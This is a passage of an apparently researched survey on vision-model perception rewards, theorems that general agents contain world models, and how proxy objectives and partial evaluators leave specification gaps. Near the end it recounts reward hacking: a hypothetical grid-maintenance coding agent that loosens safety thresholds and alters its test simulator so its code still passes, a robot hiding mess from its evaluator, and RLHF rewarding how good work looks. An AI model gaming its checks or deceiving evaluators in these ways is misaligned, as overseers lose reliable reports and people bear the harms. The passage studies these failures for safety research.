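Two of the seven families, VL-Rethinker and R1-ShareVL, offer the closest comparison because they apply reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-VL. Accuracy in judging whether points lie on the same circle rose from 65.6 per cent to 81.7 and 88.9 per cent. Accuracy on parallel lines rose from 49 per cent, about chance, to 60.6 and 62.5 per cent. Accuracy in reading a length off the diagram barely changed, and recognition of perpendicular lines did not improve. Chung and colleagues suggest that training helps most where the mark sits next to the thing it describes.

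"Gains in all seven families" should also be interpreted with some care. In R1-Onevision, supervised training on images lowered the scores in nine of ten categories. Reinforcement learning then raised the scores in nine of the ten, but five were still below the original network's.

The size of the tests probably explains most of the disagreement. An improvement of a few points would be clear over thousands of questions but could easily be missed with only 50 problems. Xiao and colleagues also trained on only about 2,100 geometry problems, while some of the released models were trained on more than 100,000 examples. Chung and colleagues did not retrain the models under matched conditions, and they warn that differences between the families can't be attributed to the training method alone.

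The two measures may also capture different abilities. A model that picks the right angle when asked about it directly may still name the wrong one in the middle of a long solution. Reasoning can also affect the answer to a two-choice question. One model's accuracy on the size of angles rose from 68.1 to 82.3 per cent after further training on text alone. Chung and colleagues found that its corrected answers contained more phrases such as "Wait", and they think it had learned to reconsider its first impression. If so, some of the improvement came from better use of information the network already encoded.

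Other results point to an improvement in perception. On two tests that present the whole problem as an image, Xiao and colleagues' own model gained 4.9 and 3.3 points from answer-only reward. These tests also require reasoning, so they do not measure perception alone. Overall, the evidence suggests that rewarding answers improves the reading of images unevenly and leaves many misreadings in place.

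Better perception did not always lead to better answers. As the models improved, Chung and colleagues found more cases in which a model answered every question about a diagram correctly and solved the text version but still failed the original problem. This resembles a planning gap, although the evidence comes from the model's answers and not from a probe of its internal state. All these figures come from small models of 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, answered more than 92 per cent of questions correctly in every category, but OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained the model.

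### Paying for an accurate description

The reward can also include a score for perception. Xiao and colleagues first had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solve the training problems. They kept the 1,442 solutions with correct answers and had a language model extract short facts about each diagram, such as "GE = 10". During training, a second language model checked which of these facts appeared correctly in each new solution. The reward also included the share of facts that did, along with a penalty for repetition.

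On the same 50 problems, the resulting model described 30 diagrams correctly, compared with 24 after training with answer-only reward and 22 before training. It improved on ten diagrams and got worse on two relative to the model before training, which is a significant difference (p = 0.04). This test does not establish that the new reward works better than answer-only reward.

Across eight benchmarks, the average score rose from 50.6 with answer-only reward to 53.0 with a perception reward and a repetition penalty added. Adding only the penalty raised the average to 51.7, so the perception reward accounts for about 1.4 points of the gain.

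The method depends on the quality of its judge. When a weaker language model checked the facts, the perception reward rose quickly and levelled off early, and the trained model did worse on two benchmarks than the model it was trained from. A vision model that scored each solution against the image, without a list of facts, was also easy to exploit. The reward it gave rose while the accuracy of the answers fell behind.

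Even a good judge rewards only the facts on the list. Xiao and colleagues deliberately limited the list to facts that help to solve the problem, leaving out details such as the colour of a line. Their reward therefore depends on more of the image than a reward for the answer alone would, but it adds no incentive to register anything the list omits.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, avoid the list. Their model writes its solution in blocks that alternate between describing the image and reasoning about it. A "blindfolded reasoner", a language model that cannot see the image, then gets the question and the descriptions. If it finds the right answer, the descriptions earn a reward of 1. This is a practical version of the test for a sufficient representation, applied to the written descriptions instead of the network's internal numbers. To discourage the model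 from describing everything, they penalise descriptions above a set length.

The blindfolded reasoner also helps to identify whether a wrong answer came from the descriptions or the reasoning. When the model's final answer is wrong but the reasoner succeeds, the descriptions were probably good enough, so training reduces the penalty on them. When both the model and the reasoner fail, training increases that penalty. A single reward for the whole solution would penalise good descriptions and bad reasoning equally.

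Wang and colleagues trained versions with and without this perception reward on the same data. On V\*, a test of fine visual detail, accuracy was 86.6 per cent with the reward and 79.7 per cent without it. The version with the reward also scored 4.7 and 4.1 points higher on two other perception tests. On three reasoning tests, the versions differed by less than a point in either direction. The version without the reward still improved on the original model in all three perception tests, by 8.3 points on V\*, though its training data included problems chosen for their visual detail.

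To check the reasoner, Wang and colleagues asked people whether each of 979 descriptions was enough to deduce the known answer. The reasoner agreed with the majority 86 per cent of the time. Of the whole sample, 9 per cent were descriptions that people found sufficient but the reasoner rejected, and 4 per cent were descriptions that people found insufficient but the reasoner accepted. However, people were not asked whether the descriptions were true of the image. A false description that leads to the right answer passes the blindfolded test, just as the misread tangent passed the check on its answer.

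## Whether broad goals force a broad picture of the world

An apple sorter or a geometry solver has one narrow job, so it can ignore much of its input. Many newer systems have to follow whatever instruction they receive. If a robot may have to fetch, move or avoid anything in a building, its designer cannot say in advance which features the robot will need. A target that covers enough goals might therefore require a system to represent almost everything, which is a serious objection to the claim that targets narrow perception.

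Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of this objection in *General agents contain world models*. They show that any agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of how its environment changes, regardless of its training or design.

### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent observes the state completely and does not randomise its choices.

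The simplest goals are to reach certain states, or take certain actions in them, now, at the next step or eventually. These can be combined into sequences, and a goal can include several sequences, any of which the agent can complete to meet it. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

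The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal $\psi$ of depth up to $n$, its chance of success must satisfy

$$P(\text{success at } \psi) \ge (1 - \delta)\, \max_{\pi} P(\text{success at } \psi \text{ under policy } \pi)$$

The failure rate $\delta$ bounds the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best achievable success. With $\delta = 0.1$, an agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time at a goal that the best policy achieves 80 per cent of the time. The theorem states that the agent's choices then determine an estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

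$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1 - P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with probability 0.3 and goals up to depth 100, the bound is 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.21 for one that guarantees only a tenth of the best success rate. The weaker agent would need to handle goals up to depth 991 to lower its bound to 0.065.

### Recovering a probability from choices

Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with a probability $p$ that we do not know. We give the robot a goal with two alternatives. It has to push the door 10 times, and it succeeds if the door opens at most $k$ times or if it opens more than $k$ times, but it has to commit to one alternative beforehand. Turning left commits it to "at most $k$" and turning right to "more than $k$". A perfect agent picks the likelier alternative, so its first move tells us which one that is. If $p$ is in fact 0.3, the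 chances are as follows:

| $k$ | Opens at most $k$ times | Opens more than $k$ times | Perfect agent turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | Right |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | Right |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | Left |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | Left |

The switch comes between 2 and 3, which happens only if $p$ is between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 pushes, the range would be only about one percentage point wide.

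An imperfect agent makes the switch less informative. With a failure rate of 0.4, it may choose the worse alternative if that alternative's chance is at least 60 per cent of the better one's. At $k = 2$ the figure is 62 per cent, so the robot might already turn left, and we would have to allow a wider range for $p$.

This method recovers $p$ from the robot's choices across many goals, with each choice giving a single bit. Richens and colleagues reason that the network's internal activations must contain the world model too, because they determine the choices. But this applies to the activations across all those goals taken together, so a probe of the network during one task could still fail to find $p$.

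The proof needs only a small set of such goals for each transition, not every goal of depth $n$. Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that broke the theorem's main assumption and failed completely at some goals. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

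### Randomised choices and hidden states

The proof assumes that the agent observes everything and never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, but its error bound is looser. It also needs the failure rate to be below one-half, because an agent that tosses a coin at every such choice achieves at least half the best success rate, and its choices reveal nothing. In the paper's example, a transition has probability 0.35, there are 20 attempts, and the failure rate is 0.2. The agent has to favour the likelier alternative only if that alternative's chance of success exceeds 62.5 per cent, so the estimate of the transition probability could be 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35.

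The result for partial observation is stranger. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states. After the agent commits to an alternative, random wandering will eventually produce the required attempts, so the agent needs to know only which alternative is more likely. It may then succeed without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if the agent were penalised for taking too long.

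If the goals refer only to observations and every state looks the same, the best policy does not depend on the transition probabilities, so no one can recover those probabilities from the policy. The warehouse robot without a microphone is in this position if nothing else it senses depends on the alarm. More goals about what it senses would not require it to know anything about alarms.

Past observations can still matter when the present one is uninformative. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) studies agents that bet on future observations, and assumes only that their regret is low on average. Suppose an alarm rang ten minutes ago in half of all cases, and a corridor looks the same either way. A door at the end is locked with probability 0.9 if the alarm rang and 0.1 if it did not. A robot whose memory is identical in both cases must bet the same way in both. If it bets "locked",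 its success rate is the best possible in one case but only a ninth of the best possible in the other, so its average shortfall, or regret, is 0.44. Randomising does not reduce this average, so a robot with lower regret must remember something about the alarm.

But if only one bet in twenty concerns the door, forgetting the alarm raises the average regret by just 0.02. A robot can therefore score very well on average while forgetting something that is decisive in a few cases.

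### When the environment changes instead of the goal

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, earlier proved a related result about agents with a fixed goal in a changing environment. The agent makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, which does not affect the environment. Researchers then intervene on the environment's variables, for instance by fixing or shifting a variable's value. If the agent is told what has changed and still decides nearly as well as possible after every such intervention, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of the environment. For a perfect agent, the model is exact. It includes even variables the agent can't observe, except in some finely tuned environments where a variable has no effect on the expected result.

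For example, a doctor might move to a ward where the patients have already had a treatment. To assess them well without retraining, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

A causal model contains more information than a table of transition probabilities. If smoke and a ringing alarm usually occur together, a robot can plan for any goal in that building by predicting the two jointly, without knowing which causes the other. But if an electrician disconnects the alarm, the robot needs to know that the smoke will remain. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

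The causal model covers only variables that influence the agent's utility, the quantity it is supposed to maximise. A fully robust delivery robot has to model the alarm if it affects parcel deliveries because people fill the aisles when it rings. Otherwise, the theorem does not require the robot to represent the alarm. Full robustness is also a demanding condition. The pneumonia network that did worse on X-rays from Indiana did not meet it, so the theorem does not imply that the network had a causal model of the disease. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to have less complete causal knowledge.

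### Goals that leave things out

The 2025 theorem requires an accurate model of every state because its goals cover every state. Suppose instead that every goal in the four-column grid with the harmless alarm specifies only a column. A model with four states is then enough for perfect performance at every depth, and the agent's choices reveal nothing about the alarm. Like a value-equivalent model, this model matches the world only where the tests apply. Nayebi notes more generally that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test.

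Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, reach a similar conclusion about agents that carry out instructions given in language. They prove that such agents must have partial world models, which make predictions only for the states and actions relevant to what users want done. In simple tabletop robot tasks, planning with partial models earned more reward than planning with full ones because there were fewer possibilities to search. A developer may therefore prefer a narrower model even when a full one is available.

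The theorem also permits large relative errors about rare events. Suppose an action sets off the fire alarm one time in a thousand. For a perfect agent with goals up to depth 100, the bound on the error is 0.0045, more than four times the true probability of 0.001. The recovered model could therefore give the alarm a probability of zero without violating the theorem.

The theorem requires even less of agents that are competent only over short horizons. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is perfect only at goals it must achieve with its next move, its choices place no useful limit on any transition probability. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. It can rank pushing a door above pulling it whether the chances of success are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

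Real agents are also competent in some places and not in others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect agent that chooses from the current state alone cannot keep its failure rate under any fixed limit below 1 if goals can be arbitrarily deep. They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition, instead of seeking a guarantee for the whole environment. Where the agent passes, their error bound shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ when the failure rate is small, faster than the $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the original theorem.

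A 625-cell maze had a key and a door at transitions that had passed this test, and a pen and some paper at transitions that had not. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but it often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. This shows how uneven a model can be, but not that the agent had to learn one, because its route planner used an explicit model from the start. The low reported errors are also partly due to selection, because the test compares the agent's choices with the true transition probability. Checking an agent this way therefore requires already having reliable data about the relevant part of the world.

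### Knowing what matters without acting on it

Even a complete world model would not make an agent care about everything in it, because transition probabilities measure how likely outcomes are, not whether they are good. Richens and colleagues describe how an environment, a goal and a policy are related. Planning derives the policy from the other two, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal, and their own method derives the model of the environment. Knowing only one of the three is not enough to determine the others.

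A more accurate model would therefore not change the behaviour of the warehouse robot that registers the alarm but gives it no weight. Even if the robot could predict that blocking the exit would trap people, it might still drive on.

Richens and colleagues say the theorem proves that the agent's policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. They also make no claims about what the agent knows in any deeper sense. A broad set of goals can therefore rule out some blind spots, but a developer still has to find out separately how the system weighs what it has learned.

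### Prediction as a broad target

Language models are first trained on a different kind of broad target, predicting the next word of a very large and varied body of text. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that this text describes events, actions and their consequences. Predicting the next word can therefore mean predicting what someone will do or what will happen as a result.

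Othello-GPT is the standard example of a model that learned more than word order. It was trained only on lists of Othello moves, and it learned to predict which moves were legal next. Nanda's linear probes could read the positions of the discs from the network's internal state. As Richens and Everitt recount, when researchers changed the network's internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to match the new position. This worked even for positions outside the training data, so the network both encoded the board and used that encoding to make its predictions.

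However, a player may place a disc only where it traps a line of the opponent's discs, so predicting legal moves requires a lot of information about the board. As the weak form of the claim predicts, the network needed much of what it learned about the board for this task, even though its training data never showed the board.

A network can predict well without such an orderly representation. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The next turn they predicted was almost always legal. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' routes, it contained streets that do not exist, some at impossible angles. The networks also often allowed different continuations after two routes to the same junction, when the continuations should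 have been the same.

Forced detours at just 1 per cent of turns cut the success rate of a network trained on shortest routes from nearly 100 per cent to about two-thirds. A network trained on random journeys did much better. Training on shortest routes did little to teach the first network what to do after a wrong turn, whereas random journeys covered far more of the possible turns.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems had learned a general law. The network predicted the paths accurately. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. The formula was not Newton's law of gravitation, and it changed from one set of solar systems to another. In the same study, networks trained on Othello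 sometimes reconstructed the wrong board, but one with the same legal next moves as the right board. The networks had kept the information that mattered for predicting the next move better than the rest of the position.

These results count against inferring a coherent world model from accurate predictions. They do not contradict the theorem on general agents, because none of the networks had been shown to achieve deep goals throughout its environment. The networks were also small and trained on a single kind of data, so the results leave open what a large language model learns from text about the same streets or planets.

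### Whether different targets lead to the same representation

If the world itself shapes what networks learn, networks with different targets should come to represent it in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks grow and take on more tasks, fewer representations can serve all the tasks, so networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality.

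Huh and colleagues compared image networks with language models using captioned pictures. For each picture, they listed the other pictures the image network represented most similarly, did the same for the captions in the language model, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. Better language models overlapped more with image networks. But the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 is complete overlap, and they left open whether this counts as strong agreement. They also accepted that networks can't fully converge if their inputs contain different information, as a picture and its caption usually do.

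Later work supports part of the hypothesis. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues translated one text model's representations into another's without training on matching pairs of texts. This would be very hard if the two models did not organise texts in similar ways. But in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that common measures of similarity rise with network size even when there is no real agreement. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in the overall shape of the representations disappeared, though the networks still tended to agree on which items were close neighbours.

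Nayebi proves a version of convergence under strict conditions. If two agents face the same tests, their regret approaches zero, and neither keeps any distinction beyond those the tests require, they end up with equivalent memories. The last condition may rarely hold, because trained networks often do keep extra distinctions, as the classifiers with merged CIFAR-10 labels did. The agreement also depends on the tests, not on the world as a whole. If none of the tests involves the fire alarm, two agents that meet the conditions will have equivalent memories that don't record whether it rang.

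## Specification gaps: what the objective and its evaluators leave out

A system can have information about something and give it no weight, as when a warehouse robot detects a fire alarm and keeps delivering parcels. It may even use the information in ways that cause harm. If the floor in front of a fire exit is a convenient place to stack parcels, an accurate map of the building helps the robot block the exit.

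The robot's reward counts only parcels. It is a proxy, an objective that stands in for what the robot's designers want. The designers also want people to be able to leave the building, but the proxy doesn't measure that. This omission is a specification gap. A better camera may remove a blind spot, but it doesn't close a specification gap because the reward stays the same.

Training may drop a feature that the objective omits, but the same objective can also reward accurate information about that feature. For example, if the omitted thing takes up space, time or money that a robot could use for parcels, the robot can earn more reward by keeping track of it and taking those resources from it.

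### Trading away what the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy objective includes only some of them. The person's utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute of the state $s$, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. The constraint $C(s) \le 0$ represents limited resources, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. The robot keeps changing the world until its proxy is as high as possible.

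Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. While any of these attributes is above its minimum, the robot can lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

Suppose a warehouse has 10 hours of work a day to divide between deliveries, $x$, and safety checks, $y$, so that $x + y = 10$. The owner's utility is $\ln x + \ln y$, but the proxy rewards only $x$.

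| Deliveries ($x$) | Safety checks ($y$) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

If the robot starts with 2 hours of deliveries, its first changes make the owner better off. Utility peaks at an even split and then falls without limit as $y$ approaches zero. The proxy rises throughout, so it does not show when utility starts to fall.

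Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions for unlimited loss. For any level of utility, the set of possible states that are at least that good must be compact, which roughly means that going too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. In the warehouse, a utility of 2.20 requires at least one hour of each activity, so utility falls below 2.20 if the robot spends more than 9 hours on deliveries. The lowest possible value of an omitted attribute must also be low enough for the damage to occur.

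Either condition can fail. If the law guaranteed 4 hours of safety checks, utility could not fall below $\ln 6 + \ln 4$, about 3.18. If the owner's utility were $x + y$, every division of the day would give a utility of 10 and the robot would do no harm. The theorem applies when no amount of one good can make up for losing too much of another.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also apply the model to a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. In this illustrative example, utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best ranking gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. A ranking that maximises only revenue and engagement gives those two about 7.1 each and the others zero, for a total of 14.1. Utility falls no further because, under this constraint, pushing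 an attribute below zero would also use up resources.

One remedy is to forbid the robot to change anything the proxy leaves out. This prevents the loss in the warehouse, but it leaves the robot with nothing to do when all 10 hours are in use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that it is hard to keep a robot from changing a large and unknown set of attributes. Another remedy is for the owner to keep revising the proxy, rewarding deliveries while an extra hour of them is worth more than an extra hour of checks, and stopping the robot at the even split. The owner then has to know which attributes currently matter most, and the robot has to work without waste and slowly enough for the owner to react.

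### Omissions that do no harm

A designer can sometimes safely leave things out of a reward function. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, a cleaning plan that earns more reward than another is never worse for the owner, because the kitchen is worth no more than either rewarded room. But if the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone (worth 1) earns more reward than cleaning both other rooms (worth 2).

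"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. For example, a cleaning robot might get a reward of 1 for each room it cleans, although the owner values the rooms differently. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, this proxy never reverses the owner's ranking. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

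The reward for two rooms is safe only if the robot's policy is deterministic. Suppose one policy cleans the attic on 60 per cent of days and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic on half of days and the kitchen every day. The first policy earns more reward, 0.6 against 0.5, because the reward leaves out the kitchen. But the first is worth 0.6 to the owner and the second is worth 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that once all randomised policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

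A hackable proxy need not lead to a bad outcome. A robot that fully maximises the reward for cleaning two rooms still cleans both. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as conservative and leave open when a hackable proxy is safe under limited optimisation. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test, which compares the optimised policy with an existing one. In its example, self-driving cars that maximise average speed block the slip roads onto a highway. This counts as reward hacking because total journey times are longer than with ordinary human drivers.

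### Wrong weights, wrong concepts and wrong scope

Omission is not the only way for a proxy to go wrong. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort the errors into three types and illustrate each with traffic:

- Wrong weights. The reward measures the right things but misjudges their relative importance. A city wants short journeys and low carbon emissions, but its reward penalises hard acceleration too little.
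- Wrong concepts. The reward measures something different from what the designers mean. The city wants short journeys and rewards high average speed.
- Wrong scope. The reward covers only part of the area or period that matters. The city monitors speed on highways alone, and the congestion moves to local streets.

Average speed can be a poor substitute for journey time because it can be higher when one car never moves. Suppose nine cars can drive at 60 kilometres an hour while a tenth waits on the slip road, but all ten drive at 50 if it joins them. Average speed is 54 if the tenth car never moves and 50 if it joins. In Pan and colleagues' simulation, small networks let the waiting car merge, while larger networks learned to stop it.

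One study tested nine faulty rewards in four simulations, which covered traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose and an Atari game. Larger networks earned less true reward in five of the nine cases: one of the four rewards with wrong weights, three of the four with wrong concepts, and the only one with the wrong scope. These are too few cases to rank the three types of fault. In the Atari game, rewarding a pilot for surviving while shooting as little as possible did no harm, because better pilots passed more checkpoints and so still scored more points.

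In most of the simulations, the faulty reward and the true reward were strongly correlated, even when optimising the faulty reward reduced the true one. A designer who compares the two on ordinary behaviour could therefore find nothing wrong.

Better information does not fix such an objective and can make the results worse. In the epidemic simulation, the proxy reward counted infections and the severity of restrictions but ignored the political cost of restrictions. When Pan and colleagues increased the rate of random testing, the system got more accurate information about infections. Its proxy reward stayed about the same, and its true reward fell slightly. If poor perception were the problem, one would expect the true reward to rise.

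### A health programme and a self-driving car

American health systems have used a faulty proxy to allocate care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that selects patients for extra help with complex conditions. The algorithm was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted the cost of each patient's care. Cost is a wrong concept in Pan and colleagues' sense.

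Costs usually rise with need, but less so for patients who have trouble getting care. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. At the score that automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups.

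Obermeyer and colleagues then trained their own predictors on the same records with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The records contained the information about illness in both cases and only the target changed, so this is good evidence that the choice of target caused much of the disparity.

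The second case combines a gap in design with a gap in perception. In March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the crash, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

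Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go. It therefore detected an object but did not recognise a person walking into the car's path. The design was too narrow because it accounted for people crossing the road only where they were supposed to.

The investigation concerned the software's design and Uber's procedures, so it does not show that a training loss caused the gap. The Board identified the probable cause of the crash as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

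### How much a safe objective has to specify

A designer can correct an objective once a failure exposes the gap. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue that this is not enough for very capable systems, because the possible failures are too numerous to exclude in advance. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its reward depends on keeping outages low and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and then changes the simulator so that its code still passes, which it can do only because it understands the grid well.

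Their theorem concerns objectives that score outcomes and not the actions that led to them. It compares two baselines. An agent that knows nothing, such as a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies still, is useless but mostly harmless. A very capable agent that optimises a goal unrelated to the designer's wishes is expected to achieve a much lower value, $\bar V$, because it may rearrange the world to suit that goal. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its value is below some threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two baselines. To stay above the threshold, the proxy $\hat r$ must carry at least this much information about the true reward $r^*$:

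$$I(r^*; \hat r) \ge \frac{1}{p}\, D\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\big)$$

Here $\bar\sigma$ measures how much the reward varies when the agent optimises the unrelated goal. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are and is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. $p$ is the highest chance a capable agent would have of bringing about any particular outcome if it tried. If $p$ is small, most of the safe outcomes a designer might name will turn out to be impossible, so the designer has to identify about $1/p$ of them.

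Whether this amount is prohibitive depends on the numbers. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a million. The divergence is then about 2.3 bits, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is less than a typical photograph. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a single outcome could take terabytes to specify and that a designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. The divergence would reach even one terabyte only if safe outcomes were so rare that $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ had trillions of zeros after the decimal point.

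The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. But a designer who objects to one blackout will presumably object to similar blackouts, and a trained reward model may generalise in the same way. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes with identical rewards. They argue that grouping may not reduce the burden much, but they assume that an agent can bring about either every outcome in a group or none. They leave more realistic forms of generalisation to later work.

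They also prove that a proxy with very little information can do better than the know-nothing agent if the system optimises it only weakly. The lower bound applies to an objective that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. Repeated correction could reduce how much the designer has to specify at the start, as in the warehouse example.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

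A robot could also allow for the possibility that its designer forgot something. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who builds a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt and doesn't consider that it might meet lava. A robot that optimises her reward as written may drive into the lava.

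Their method treats the stated reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights that the designer gave to the features, $w^*$ the weights she really wants, and $\tilde M$ the training environment. Then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top} \phi(\xi)\,]\big)$$

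where $\phi(\xi)$ lists how much of each feature the robot meets on the path $\xi$ that it takes in training, and $\beta$ is how good the designer is assumed to be at choosing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to turn this into a probability for each possible set of true weights.

Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1 and the true penalty for entering lava is either 0 or 10. The training map contains no lava, so both lava penalties lead to the same behaviour there, and neither that behaviour nor the stated reward shows which is correct. On a new map, a direct route takes 6 steps and crosses one cell of lava, while a detour takes 10 steps and avoids it. The direct route scores −6 if lava is harmless and −16 if it isn't. The detour scores −10 either way, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour.

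The cautious planning matters as much as the inference. A robot that gave the larger penalty a 30 per cent probability and maximised average reward would value the direct route at −9 and cross the lava.

In simulations, robots that used the method entered lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no lava detector and received each map cell as 50 raw numbers. Results were worse when the reward used the output of a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and the target, since the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. If the robot represents lava and the target identically, every possible reward gives them the same value, so uncertainty about the reward cannot make the robot avoid one and approach the other. The method can therefore address a specification gap only if the system can perceive what the designer forgot.

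The method also relies on training not containing whatever the designer forgot. If the training map had contained lava and the stated reward had sent the robot through it, the robot would have inferred that the designer didn't mind. The health algorithm had a similar problem. Its data included sick patients with low costs from the start, so no unfamiliar situation arose to signal that cost might not be what the designers wanted.

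Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name two further limits. First, the true reward, or something close to it, must be among the possibilities the robot considers. Second, a robot that plans for the worst case avoids pleasant surprises, such as a large pot of gold, as well as dangers such as lava. They expect that asking the designer about unfamiliar situations will be essential.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

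Developers of chatbots and other assistants usually train a reward function on people's judgements instead of writing one by hand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and a network learns to predict which one they prefer. Evaluators can penalise problems that no designer thought to list, but only if they notice them. The learned reward therefore has gaps wherever the evaluators' view is incomplete, in addition to any shortcuts it picks up.

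*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests that a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its vision. If a person gives the reward, the robot can earn it by hiding the mess from them.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem for a system that observes everything and an evaluator who does not. The evaluator sees an observation $o$, forms a belief about what happened, and judges the result by its expected value under that belief. Ordinary RLHF ignores the difference between the belief and the facts. It therefore trains the system to maximise

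$$G_{\text{obs}} = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

where $B(s \mid o)$ is the probability that the evaluator gives to the sequence of events $s$, and $G(s)$ is its true value to the evaluator. The system is rewarded for how good its work looks.

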